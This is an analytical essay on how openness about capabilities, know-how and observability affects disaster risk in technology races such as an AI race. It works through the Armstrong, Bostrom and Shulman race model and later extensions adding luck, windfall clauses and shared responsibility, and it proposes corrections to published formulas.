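# How openness between great powers changes the risks of technology races

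## What rivals can know about each other, and which risks are at stake

In a technology race, two or more states or firms each try to be first to build something that would give them a large advantage. Such races produced the atomic bomb, the long-range missile and the satellite, and some scholars expect advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to develop in a similar way. Racers usually work in some secrecy, so they estimate a rival's progress from partial evidence. Those estimates affect how fast and how carefully they work.

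Letting rivals see each other could make a race safer or more dangerous. A government that overestimates its rival may rush needlessly, and better information would calm it. But that information could also reveal that the rival is close behind, which may make the government rush. The effect also depends on what the rivals can see and which danger is being considered.

### Three kinds of openness

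The philosopher Bostrom points out in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that openness has several dimensions, each a matter of degree. Three of them matter most for races.

Capability information is knowledge of how far each side's technology has advanced, but not of how to copy it. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, American officials discovered that they had underestimated the Soviet programme, but they did not learn from the launch how to build a rocket.

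Know-how consists of the designs, methods, code or knowledge of materials that let another side build the technology. Soviet spies obtained know-how from the American atomic bomb project. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) cites an estimate that this probably saved the Soviet Union a year or two.

Observability is how soon and how surely one side can see what the other is doing, especially whether it has slowed or stopped. Knowing that a rival has ten battleships is capability information, while observability is being able to notice, within months, that it has started an eleventh. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit their construction of capital ships, the largest warships. They needed no inspectors because ordinary espionage could reliably verify the limits, according to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*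 (Coe and Vaynman 2019).

Formal models tend to use either the probability that a state or firm discovers what its rival is doing or the time it takes to find out, which are separate quantities. Coe and Vaynman use the probability that a state detects its rival secretly arming in a given period, which is higher if the rival has admitted monitors. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) instead assume that a firm learns its rival has stopped after a random delay that averages 1/ω, so if ω is 4 per year, the average delay is three months. They also separate observability from trust, which in their model is the belief that the rival is a rational player and not one who would never stop. A firm can therefore observe its rival perfectly and still expect it to keep racing.

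Rivals can also be open about safety methods, the techniques that make a technology less likely to go wrong. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) notes that this was possible partly because the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive weapons information. AI safety methods are not always so easy to separate from sensitive knowledge. One of the paper's examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. This can make a model both safer and more capable, so a state that shares such a method may also be giving its rival know-how for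 building more capable models.

### Two kinds of risk

A race can end in a disaster caused by hasty development or in a war between the rivals. These risks have different causes, and evidence about one often doesn't apply to the other.

Biological weapons show that developing a technology can do harm even without an attack. A laboratory in the Soviet biological weapons programme caused an anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk that killed scores of people. Genetic evidence suggests that the virus behind the influenza epidemic of 1977–78 probably came from a laboratory too. In the race models, "disaster" means an outcome of unsafe development that harms all sides, including the winner, so a local accident like the anthrax outbreak would not qualify. Fudenberg and Koh also explicitly assume that the danger comes from developing the technology and not from using it. A firm that stops development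 can therefore keep profiting from what it has already built without adding to the danger.

A technology race can lead to war without any accident. If one state's project is about to shift the balance of power, a rival may start a preventive war, attacking while it is still the stronger side to stop the other from gaining strength. Invasion is the extreme case, but a worried state can also use limited strikes, covert action against the other government, or sanctions.

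Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that states have far more control over the risk of disaster than over whether war breaks out. A state can keep the danger from biological research low by working more slowly, but it cannot decide alone whether a rival will attack. Their own model covers only disaster, which is a reasonable way to keep the mathematics manageable but omits effects on the risk of war. If a state reveals that it has a long lead, its rival might stop hurrying, which lowers the risk of disaster, but it might also start planning an air strike.

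### Safety against speed

Research on disaster risk usually starts from a safety-performance trade-off, in which making a technology safer means getting it later or making it less powerful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this trade-off by giving each team a fixed capability and letting it choose a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score finishes first, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus that team's safety level.

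In this invented example, the leader, the side ahead in the race, has a capability of 1.5, and the laggard has 1.3. The table shows three steps.

| Step | Leader's safety | Leader's score | Laggard's safety | Laggard's score | Winner | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both take full precautions | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.3 | Leader | 0% |
| Laggard cuts corners | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.55 | Laggard | 25% |
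| Leader responds | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.55 | Leader | 10% |

Whether the laggard would make the cut in the second row depends on enmity, which is how much worse a side finds a rival's safe victory than its own. In the model, a side's own safe victory is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's safe victory is worth 1 minus enmity. With enmity at 0.5, a laggard that keeps full precautions loses the race and gets 0.5. If it cuts its safety to 0.75, it wins with a three-in-four chance of avoiding disaster, which is worth 0.75, so it makes the cut. With enmity at 0.1, a safe defeat is worth 0.9. To win, the laggard would have to drop its safety below 0.8, which would make victory worth less than 0.8, so it does better to stay safe and lose.

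An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no side can gain by changing its own choice alone. It need not be good for anyone. When enmity is 0.1, full precautions on both sides are an equilibrium, because the leader already wins safely and the laggard would not gain by cutting its precautions. They are not an equilibrium when enmity is 0.5. The last row of the table is not an equilibrium either, since the laggard would now gain by cutting its precautions again.

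Enmity can be high even between states that don't hate each other, if the loser of the race would be much less secure. Emery-Xu and colleagues distinguish this case from that of states that are already rivals. Even bitter enemies have little reason to cut corners over a next-generation fighter jet, because coming second would do them little harm.

The calculation above assumed public information, meaning that each side knew both capabilities. Under private information, each side knows only its own. A laggard at 1.3 then cannot tell whether its rival is at 1.5 or 0.4, so it must choose one level of safety for all the rivals it might face. Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that do not know even their own capability. They thought this was close to the state of AI research when they wrote, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. If giving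 the sides more information makes disaster more likely, that is an information hazard, a harm that comes from true information being known.

Another simplification in the table is that a score of 0.55 always beats 0.5. In real research, a weaker team sometimes wins by luck. Decisiveness is how strongly a small lead in performance determines who wins. When decisiveness is low, luck matters a good deal.

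### How secrecy ends

Secrecy can end because a state gives it up, a rival breaks it, or the technology is hard to hide. Each route produces a different mix of openness.

Published research mostly gives rivals know-how. Physicists in the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union were still publishing important results on nuclear fission at the start of the 1940s. Such work also gives rivals an idea of how capable the researchers are, though it may reveal little about what those researchers are doing now.

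A test that others can detect gives them capability information. States sometimes stage tests for this purpose, to deter rivals, and Emery-Xu and colleagues put the American and Soviet hydrogen bomb tests of 1952 and 1953 in this class. The first Soviet atomic test, on 29 August 1949, was different because, according to the History News Network, the Soviets had no idea that the United States could identify a nuclear blast. An American aircraft with special filters picked up radioactive debris over the North Pacific. The National Security Archive, a Washington institute that publishes declassified documents, records that this was the detection system's 112th alert, and that natural events such as earthquakes had set off the other 111. On 9 September the CIA's *Report of Surveilance* (1949) still listed volcanic activity and gases from an American plant at Hanford as possible causes. President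 Truman, in *Atomic Explosion Occurs in the U.S.S.R* (1949), announced the explosion on 23 September, only 25 days after it happened, but the Americans had been unsure for much of that time. Coe and Vaynman's model does not include false alarms like the 111 earlier ones.

Satellites and other overhead imagery can show the number and quality of a rival's forces, and repeated images show whether either is increasing. They work well for large objects outdoors but poorly for activity inside a laboratory. Espionage is less predictable. A spy may bring home a blueprint, an estimate of the rival's progress, or news that a project has stopped. Unlike treaty inspection, neither method requires the other side's consent.

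Inspection is meant to provide observability by opening a state's sites or airspace so that others can verify that it is keeping an agreement. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, members could fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory with standardised sensors. But inspectors see more than they came to check. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) gives the example of a state that has to reveal where its military bases are to prove that they do not hold a weapon, which makes the bases possible targets in a later war. Britain resisted arms inspections between the world wars because it feared that they would expose its military weaknesses. Inspection can also end abruptly. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts that Russia suspended its part in the transparency process of New START, a treaty limiting American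 and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, a year after it invaded Ukraine.

Finally, a rival can copy a product. Anyone who can buy or use it can measure how well it works, and sometimes figure out how to make it. In AI, a developer can train one model on another's outputs to reproduce its abilities, a technique called distillation. Copying still takes time and effort, so the original maker keeps a lead for a while. And rivals can learn little from a product on the market about what its maker has in the laboratory, or whether work there has paused.

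### Four kinds of evidence

Researchers have approached the question with formal models, controlled experiments, historical cases and observation of the present competition in AI.

A model's results depend on its assumptions, so the assumptions deserve as much attention as the results. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, studies an ideal form of open source in which every laboratory publishes its capability findings at once. No real industry works like that, but the assumption isolates one mechanism. Some models cannot address certain questions at all. Fudenberg and Koh observe that the race in Armstrong and colleagues' model is static: the teams choose their safety once, so no team can watch another stop. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge, among other limits, that states in their model cannot choose to disclose information or to spy.

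In experiments, volunteers play racers for small stakes. The experimenter can change one thing, such as whether players see each other's progress, and hold the rest constant to test whether people behave as the equilibrium predicts. The results are much weaker evidence about how governments behave, because a government has advisers, domestic rivals and far more to lose.

Historical cases involve real stakes, but they are few, and in each of them several things changed at once. Emery-Xu and colleagues sort races into four types, by whether information was public or private and whether the gap between the rivals was small or large, and their summary table has one historical case for each. One case per type can show that a mechanism is plausible, but is weak evidence of how often it operates. Coe and Vaynman also work from just three historical contexts, though they say these account for almost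 40% of all global arming in the past two centuries. Lessons from old cases may also not apply to AI. An article in War on the Rocks, an outlet on defence and foreign policy, points out that some nuclear agreements rested partly on each side accepting that it was vulnerable to the other. An AI race that might give the winner a lasting monopoly may offer no such basis for restraint.

The AI competition can be observed as it happens. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, agreed that this would be better, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reports that more than 1,300 computer scientists have since signed an open letter urging the US government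 to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing, or deliberately slowing development so that safety work can keep up. These statements are good evidence of what people in the race say they want, but much weaker evidence of what a laboratory would do if it stopped and could not tell whether the others had.

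## A model in which knowing more makes the race more dangerous

In the example above, the leader had a capability of 1.5 and the laggard 1.3, and each had a reason to cut its precautions whenever the other did. With enmity at 0.5, they keep cutting until the leader's safety falls to 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. But if each team knew only its own capability, the same leader would take full precautions and still win, and there would be no risk of disaster.

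Armstrong and colleagues worked out the risk for any number of teams in a model published as a technical report in 2013 and in the journal *AI and Society* in 2016. They concluded that the danger usually grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities or their own. They present this as an information hazard.

The term comes from Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011). Some of his examples are information that a malicious person could use, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. Capability information instead does harm by changing teams' incentives. A closer comparison is Bostrom's example of the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who puts on a blindfold can't reliably swerve in time, so the other driver has to. Ignorance in chicken helps one driver at the other's expense, whereas in the race model it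 can leave every team better off.

### The full set-up

Any number of teams, n, can take part. Each team's capability is drawn independently at random between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. The rules for safety (s), scores and disaster are the same as before, and every team has the same enmity, e, towards every other team.

The number µ measures how much skill can affect a team's score relative to safety precautions. Full precautions lower the score by one point. If µ is 0.5, that is more than the whole capability of the strongest possible team, so a team can gain more by taking risks than by being skilled. If µ is 6, the differences in skill are usually much larger than anything a team could gain by skipping precautions. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, describe µ as the difficulty of developing the technology relative to the difficulty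 of making it fully safe.

Armstrong and colleagues solve the race for public information, private information and no information. With no information, a team doesn't know even its own capability. The teams know n, µ and e in all three cases.

### Public information: the gap decides

When all capabilities are public, only the two best teams matter. Let Δ be the gap between their capabilities, and s the leader's safety. To overtake the leader, the runner-up has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning would then be worth about s − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. Overtaking pays if

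s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to es > Δ.

The leader can therefore hold off the runner-up only by keeping its safety at or below Δ/e. It chooses the highest safety level that works, which is Δ/e if the gap Δ is smaller than the enmity e, and full safety otherwise.

In the example, the gap is 0.2 and the enmity 0.5, so the leader's safety is 0.4. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the laggard's safety in such a close race as 1 − e times the leader's, or 0.2 here. Both teams then score 1.1, and the model breaks the tie in favor of the more capable team. If the laggard cut its safety to 0.19, it would win, but winning would be worth only 0.19 to it, while letting the leader win is worth 0.2. If the leader became more careful, it would lose to the laggard and get only 0.1. Neither can gain by changing course alone, so this is an equilibrium, but it is a bad one for both. The leader gets 0.4, which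 is less than the 0.5 it would get from losing to a team that took full precautions.

The teams' absolute strength has no effect on this result. Two excellent teams 0.2 apart in strength cut their precautions exactly as far as two poor teams with the same gap.

To get the overall risk, Armstrong and colleagues average 1 − Δ/e over all possible gaps, counting the risk as zero when the gap is larger than the enmity. The probability density of a gap Δ between the best two of n teams is n(µ − Δ)ⁿ⁻¹/µⁿ, and the average gap is µ/(n + 1). If µ is smaller than e, the gap is always smaller than the enmity, and the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)). If µ is larger, some gaps are wider than the leader needs for full safety, and the extra width doesn't reduce the risk further. The table below includes the correction for this.

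### Private information: the weak take risks

A team that knows only its own capability, x, can't respond to the gap between itself and its rivals. It has to judge a small cut in safety, ε, across all the rivals it might be facing.

In equilibrium, a more capable team always has a higher score, because otherwise it would do better to throw away some of its capability. A team therefore wins if all n − 1 others are weaker, which has probability (x/µ)ⁿ⁻¹. The cut would make the team less safe in the races it was going to win anyway, so it would lose ε times that probability.

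The benefit is that it overtakes rivals that are slightly stronger. Each of these extra wins is worth es, the difference between winning at safety s and losing to a nearly identical team. How many rivals it overtakes depends on how closely the scores are bunched. If s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability, the cut increases the chance of winning by

ε(n − 1)xⁿ⁻² / ((1 − s′)µⁿ⁻¹).

When the cost and benefit are equal, most of the terms cancel and leave es(n − 1) = x(1 − s′). The solution is a safety level proportional to capability:

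s = x/K, where K = e(n − 1) + 1.

A team takes full precautions if its capability is at least K, which is 1.5 when there are two teams and an enmity of 0.5. The leader in the example has a capability of 1.5, so it chooses a safety of 1. The laggard has a capability of 1.3 and chooses a safety of 0.87. Each team's score is its capability minus its safety, so the leader wins by 0.5 to 0.43.

The weakest teams cut back on safety first. They almost never win a race in which everyone is careful, so they give up little by taking risks. Slightly stronger teams then have to cut back too to stay ahead, and so on up the scale, but the effect weakens at each step because stronger teams have more to lose from a risky victory.

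The overall risk is the average of 1 − s(x) over the possible winners. This is 1 − nµ/((n + 1)K) if µ is below K, and Kⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) otherwise.

### No information: one choice for everyone

Teams that don't know even their own capability are all in the same position, so they choose the same safety level s and each has a 1/n chance of winning. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and each extra win is again worth es. But the cut also adds risk in the races the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. Setting esε/µ equal to ε/n gives s = µ/(en), or full safety if that exceeds 1.

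The three solutions, which integration over the possible winners and gaps confirms, are as follows.

| What teams know | Winner's safety (never above 1) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en) if µ < en; otherwise 0 |
| Their own | x/K | 1 − nµ/((n + 1)K) if µ < K; otherwise Kⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) |
| Everyone's | Δ/e | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) if µ < e; otherwise 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ) |

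### What the formulas give in numbers

Armstrong and colleagues plot their results as curves. The percentages in the next table are calculated here from the formulas.

| Teams | Enmity | µ | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0% | 70% | 19% |
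| 2 | 0.5 | 6 | 0% | 2.1% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 6 | 0% | 0.5% | 18.7% |

Having no information is at least as safe as having private or public information in every row and throughout the model. Whether public information is safer than private information depends on the number of teams, µ and enmity. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and µ at 2, moving from private to public information raises the risk from 33% to 42%. With five teams, it makes almost no difference. When µ and enmity are both low, public information is much safer. With µ at 0.5 and enmity at 0.1, it cuts the risk from 70% to 19%.

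The claim in the paper's abstract that the danger increases the more teams know about each other is too strong. The paper's discussion of its results mentions an exception for low µ and low enmity, and Bova and colleagues also found that public information can be safer when enmity is low enough.

### Close races and weak winners

Some races are dangerous under private information and others under public information. Examples of both are easy to find with two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 2.

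| Capabilities | Risk if private | Risk if public |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.3 | 0% | 60% |
| 0.6 and 0.1 | 60% | 0% |

In the first race, both teams are strong and close together. If they can't see each other, the leader knows it is strong and has no reason to take risks. If they can, the leader sees a rival just behind it and has to cut precautions to stay in front.

The teams in the second race are both weak, and one is far ahead of the other. A leader with a capability of 0.6 that doesn't know its rival's capability must assume it may well be behind, so it takes large risks. With public information, it would know that its rival was too far behind to catch up, and it could take full precautions.

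So whether openness helps on average depends on which kind of race is more common. A private race is dangerous only if the winner is weak. Since the most capable team wins, every team must then be weak, which is very unlikely if µ is high. Doubling µ halves each team's chance of falling below a given level, so with two teams, the chance that both do falls to a quarter. The chance of a close race falls only by about half. At an enmity of 1, doubling µ from 4 to 8 reduces the private risk from 8.3% to 2.1%, but the public risk only from 23% to 12%.

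At low µ, weak teams are the norm and secrecy is the greater danger. Under the formulas, public information is safer than private information for any number of teams whenever µ is below the enmity e and e is below 1. With two teams, public information remains safer until µ reaches about 1.67 at an enmity of 0.5, or about 4.1 at an enmity of 0.1. At an enmity of 1, the two risks are equal up to a µ of 1, and public information is more dangerous beyond that.

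Enmity matters so much because it determines how large a lead a team needs to choose full safety. At an enmity of 0.1, a lead of 0.1 is enough, so a leader that knows its rival's capability seldom has to cut safety. Lower enmity helps much less under private information. With two teams, reducing enmity from 1 to 0.1 lowers K only from 2 to 1.1, and a team with a capability of 0.3 would still choose a safety level of just 0.27.

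Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to share more when µ and enmity are both low, and to keep their knowledge to themselves when either is higher. This advice would be hard to follow because they don't estimate µ or enmity for any real technology, and the advice reverses within a fairly narrow range of both. At an enmity of 0.5, a government that believed µ was 1.5 when it was really 2 would choose the wrong policy. The mistake would add little risk, though, because the two policies carry similar risks near the point where the advice reverses.

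### Why more teams usually add risk

With no information, each new team reduces everyone's chance of winning. A team that is unlikely to win has less to lose by making its own victory riskier, while the benefit of a small cut in safety stays the same. At an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 0% to 60%.

More teams also make public races more dangerous, because the leader is more likely to have a close rival. If µ is 2, the average gap between the best two teams is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five. The gap shrinks even though the leader is usually stronger when there are more teams.

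Under private information, adding teams has two opposite effects on risk. At an enmity of 0.5, K is 1.5 for two teams and 3 for five, so a team of any given strength below 3 is less careful in the larger race. But a larger race is also less likely to consist only of weak teams.

At a µ of 6, the second effect is stronger. With two teams, only those below 1.5 cut their precautions. The chance that both are below that level is 1 in 16, and the average risk is then one third, so the overall risk is 2.1%. With five teams, those below 3 cut their precautions, but the chance that all five are below 3 is only 1 in 32. The average risk is then also lower, at one sixth, because the best of five weak teams tends to be close to the level at which it would be fully safe. This makes the overall risk 0.5%.

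This reversal requires a fairly high µ. At an enmity of 0.5, five teams are safer than two only if µ is above about 3.8. At a µ of 2, going from two teams to five raises the private risk from 19% to 44%. The reversal also depends on the teams staying ignorant of each other. At a µ of 6, going from two teams to five raises the risk in a public race from 8.1% to 18.7%. Armstrong and colleagues therefore favour merging teams over splitting them. They say splitting would help only in very specific situations, and only if the separated teams could somehow be made to forget each other's capabilities.

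### Which assumptions matter most

The safest case, in which teams have no information, is also the least realistic. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat it as a lower bound on what states know, since a real state probably has at least some idea of how to build the technology. Setting this case aside removes a large part of the information hazard. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and µ at 2, the risk is 0% when the teams know nothing, 33% when each knows its own capability, and 42% when each also knows its rival's. Teams could hardly avoid learning their own capability while doing the work, so only the rise from 33% to 42% comes from openness between rivals.

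In the model, learning about your own capability also has no benefit except to help you choose how much risk to take. A real team that finds out how far its technology has come may also learn how dangerous it is, and become more careful. The model can't include this because it gives each safety level a fixed, known chance of disaster. For decisions about openness, the useful comparison is between private and public information, and which is more dangerous in the model depends on µ and enmity.

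The model also assumes that the state with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues call this a strong assumption because it requires states to know exactly how research effort turns into results. It matters most in close public races, where a runner-up wins outright by getting its score just above the leader's, so even a tiny cut to safety can be worth making. If luck also played a part, the same cut would improve the runner-up's chances only slightly. The next section examines how much this changes the result.

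The model also counts only the winner's precautions, so a losing team can't cause harm however reckless it is. This doesn't fit a technology that is dangerous to test. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety count as well, they found that states become more willing to sacrifice safety, because each is less responsible for the outcome. The model assumes that a disaster leaves every team with nothing. Bova and colleagues point out that such a disaster could be an accident that led to a complete ban on the technology, as well as the end of civilisation.

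Finally, the teams play once and choose their safety levels at the same time. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach the equilibrium gradually, with each cutting its safety a little in response to the others. This is plausible, but teams that can follow each other's precautions this closely could presumably also notice when a rival stops cutting, and hold back in return. Teams that choose only once, at the same time, cannot respond this way, and models in which rivals respond over time can reach different conclusions.

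The teams in the model also cannot make agreements. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that secrecy can hinder trust and so make agreements harder to reach. Leaving out this effect is a serious flaw in a comparison of secrecy and openness, because an agreement could remove far more risk than secrecy does.

Bova and colleagues add an agreement to the model to show how much one could achieve. Under this agreement, called a windfall clause, developers promise to give a share of any extremely large profits to good causes. The losers value those donations as much as the winner does, so the clause narrows the difference between winning and losing and works like a reduction in enmity.

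Suppose the leader and laggard in the example, at 1.5 and 1.3, value a donated prize at 70% of one they keep. By the paper's formulas, a pledge to donate 68% of the prize would be just enough to make the laggard stop trying to overtake. The leader could then take full precautions, and the risk would fall from 60% to zero. The leader's payoff would rise from 0.4 to about 0.8, even after it gave away most of the prize, and the laggard's would rise from 0.2 to about 0.64.

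The two teams could calculate that 68% only if they knew the gap between them. Bova and colleagues find that firms often have a stronger incentive to sign such a clause once all capabilities are public, because they can set the pledge no higher than it needs to be. When enmity is high, though, the incentive can be somewhat weaker than before. The information that makes a close race more dangerous can therefore also make it easier to negotiate a way out. But the winner would have to keep its promise after the race was over. Bova and colleagues note that a firm with a windfall that large might be able to disrupt legal proceedings against it, and a victorious state would be even harder to hold to its promise.

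## What changes when luck also decides the race

In the model so far, a team always wins if its score is 0.01 higher than its rival's. Real research is less predictable. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager recount that Soviet physicists discovered that graphite could slow neutrons before Enrico Fermi became the first to use it for that purpose, but they failed to apply the discovery in their nuclear programme.

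A model by Emery-Xu and colleagues in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* adds this kind of luck. It has two states, with the same payoffs and the same trade-off between safety and performance as before, but a higher score makes victory more likely without guaranteeing it.

### How the formula works

Let d be one side's score minus its rival's, and m the decisiveness of the race. The side's chance of winning is

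1 / (1 + exp(−md)),

where exp is the exponential function. This is a logistic curve. If m is 0, each side has a 50% chance whatever it does. As m grows without limit, the side with the higher score becomes certain to win, which brings back the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

The middle column below gives the leader's chance of winning when its score is 0.2 higher. To illustrate what the values of m mean, the last column gives the chance of winning for a side that drops every precaution while an equally capable rival keeps them all, a score gap of 1.

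| Decisiveness (m) | Chance with a lead of 0.2 | Chance after dropping all precautions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 73% |
| 6 | 77% | 99.8% |
| 50 | 99.995% | almost 100% |

When m is 6, luck still matters a good deal if the scores are close, but very little if one side is reckless and the other is careful.

### The jump at the moment of overtaking

When luck plays no part in a race, a tiny cut in safety can turn a runner-up's certain defeat into certain victory. A 2018 post, *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, calls this jump in the payoffs a cliff and argues that it drives the race to the bottom in simple models. A tiny extra risk of disaster is always worth taking if it brings a sizeable gain.

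The post replaces the cliff with a smooth chance of winning and derives a rule. Cutting precautions pays only if

(proportional fall in safety) / (proportional rise in the chance of winning) < share of the expected payoff lost if the rival wins instead.

For two equally capable rivals who both take full precautions, the share on the right is their enmity, e. If one of them cuts its safety by 1%, its chance of winning rises by about 0.5m% under the logistic formula, so the left side is 2/m. At an enmity of 0.5, cutting corners is worthwhile only if m is above 4. Even at the maximum enmity of 1, m has to be above 2.

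Above those thresholds, both rivals settle at a safety level of 2/(me), where e is enmity. When e is 0.5, safety is 0.67 if m is 6 and 0.08 if m is 50. Without luck, safety would be zero, because two exactly equal rivals would undercut each other until neither took any precautions.

The post also suggests why secrecy looked helpful in the earlier model. A team that doesn't know its rival's capability can't tell where the cliff is, so its uncertainty smooths the payoffs much as luck does. If luck has already smoothed them, secrecy adds less. One reader commented that real payoffs may be smoother still, because a developer that comes second can often capture a lot of value. Another objected that the main pressure to favour capabilities comes from developers' need for a steady stream of slightly better products to earn money and hire staff. This pressure is present in every round, and removing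 the cliff would not remove it.

### Close races and lopsided races

Luck gives a careless laggard some chance of winning, which makes disaster more likely. It also reduces the benefit of cutting corners, which makes both sides more careful.

The table compares these effects for the two pairs of rivals from the previous section. It gives the chance of disaster under public information with an enmity of 0.5, calculated here by solving for the equilibrium at each level of decisiveness.

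| Decisiveness (m) | Capabilities 1.5 and 1.3 | Capabilities 0.6 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 6 | 28% | 6% |
| 50 | 67% | 11% |
| No luck | 60% | 0% |

In the close race, the leader's safety rises from 0.40 without luck to 0.77 when m is 6, and the laggard's rises from 0.20 to 0.65. The laggard now wins 38% of the time, but both sides are so much more careful that the risk falls by more than half.

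Luck adds some risk to the lopsided race, which otherwise has none. When m is 6, the leader still takes full precautions, but the laggard lowers its safety to 0.71 and wins 22% of the time.

The risk in the close race is also higher at an m of 50 than with no luck. When luck plays even a small part, the leader needs a margin over the laggard, so it cuts its safety further, to 0.35. Emery-Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern in their simulations. The average risk under public information rose sharply with decisiveness, then declined slightly once m passed about 20.

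### What happens when rivals disclose their capabilities

As in the earlier model, disclosure leads rivals to take more care over safety if they turn out to be far apart and to cut it if they turn out to be close, but luck changes how strongly they react.

Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that under no information and private information, risk rises with decisiveness unless the risk is zero. For public information, they prove only that risk is higher at extreme decisiveness than when luck decides everything. They also find that no information is never riskier than private information. In their main example, where µ is 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, their formula gives a risk with no information of about 5% when decisiveness (m) is 6, and 20% without luck.

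Their most important result is that, in the same example, private information is riskier when m is below about 6 and public information is riskier above that. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft of the same work, gives figures on either side of the switch. At an m of 4, the winner's average safety is 0.639 under private information and 0.689 under public information, so the risks are 36% and 31%. At an m of 7, the risks are about 45% and 47%. The draft prints the enmity for these figures as 0.2, but they match the example with an enmity of 0.9.

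The published explanation is that luck reduces the incentive to cut safety fastest in close races where capabilities are public. The logistic curve is steepest when two scores are nearly equal, so a small cut in safety raises the chance of winning by m/4 times the size of the cut. If m halves, so does this benefit. States with private information expect a wider gap, where the curve is flatter, so a change in m gives them less reason to change their behaviour. The paper concludes that openness about capabilities is safer early in a race or in a new field, when success is uncertain, and that secrecy is safer near the finish.

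### Does the switch hold up?

That conclusion depends on the solution for private information, which appears to contain an error. In the model, luck acts on the gap between the two states' scores, but the paper's formula for private information applies it to the gap between their capabilities. These gaps differ because a more capable state uses part of its advantage for safety.

In the paper's solution for m = 4, a state with a capability of 1.08 is 0.48 ahead of a state at 0.60, but its score is only about 0.27 higher. Luck should therefore decide more of these races than it does under the formula, and cutting corners should bring less benefit. A state at 0.60 could do better by raising its safety from 0.49 to 0.60, so the published choices are not an equilibrium of the game as described.

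Solving the private-information race again with luck applied to the scores gives a risk of about 23% at an m of 4, compared with 36% in the draft. The risk under public information is 31%, so private information is now the safer of the two, the reverse of the draft's result. At an m of 2.5, the risks are about 7% for private information and 10% for public. These rough calculations use six levels of capability and cover only one combination of µ and enmity. But the same six levels reproduce the draft's figure for private information when I use the draft's formula, so the coarse grid is unlikely to explain the difference.

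If the recalculation is right, private information is safer in the paper's main example even at moderate decisiveness, and the switch at 6 disappears. The solution for public information does not have this problem, so the finding that luck makes close rivals more careful still holds. Openness can still be safer when µ and enmity are both low, as it was in the earlier model. The paper doesn't establish that openness is generally safer whenever a race is uncertain.

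A separate, smaller error affects the case without luck. Emery-Xu and colleagues state that public information is then riskier than private information if

µ > ((e + 1)³ + e²) / 3e.

The cube should almost certainly be a square. For two teams and µ of at least e + 1, the formulas in the previous section give a private risk of (e + 1)²/(3µ²) and a public risk of e/µ − e²/(3µ²). The public risk is larger when

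µ > ((e + 1)² + e²) / 3e.

With enmity at 0.5, the corrected threshold is 5/3, which matches the 1.67 in the previous section, while the printed threshold is 2.42. For any µ between the two, the printed threshold wrongly implies that private information is the riskier case.

Even the corrected version holds only for enmity up to about 0.62. Above that, the two risks become equal at a µ below e + 1. In that range, even the strongest possible team with private information cuts its precautions, and a different formula applies. At an enmity of 0.9, the risks are equal at a µ of about 1.44, the value in the paper's main example. Without luck, both risks at that point are 49.5%.

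### When the loser can also cause a disaster

Emery-Xu and colleagues count the loser's precautions too by making overall safety a weighted average, with a weight of γ on the winner's safety and 1 − γ on the loser's. The earlier model is the case where γ is 1. When γ is 0.5, both sides' safety counts equally.

Sharing responsibility makes each state less careful. If γ is 0.5, a state that wins gets only half the benefit of its own precautions, because the other half of the risk depends on its rival. Its precautions now also make a rival's victory safer, but a state with high enmity cares little about that. The problem resembles pollution, where each country pays the full cost of its own cuts but shares the benefit with everyone else.

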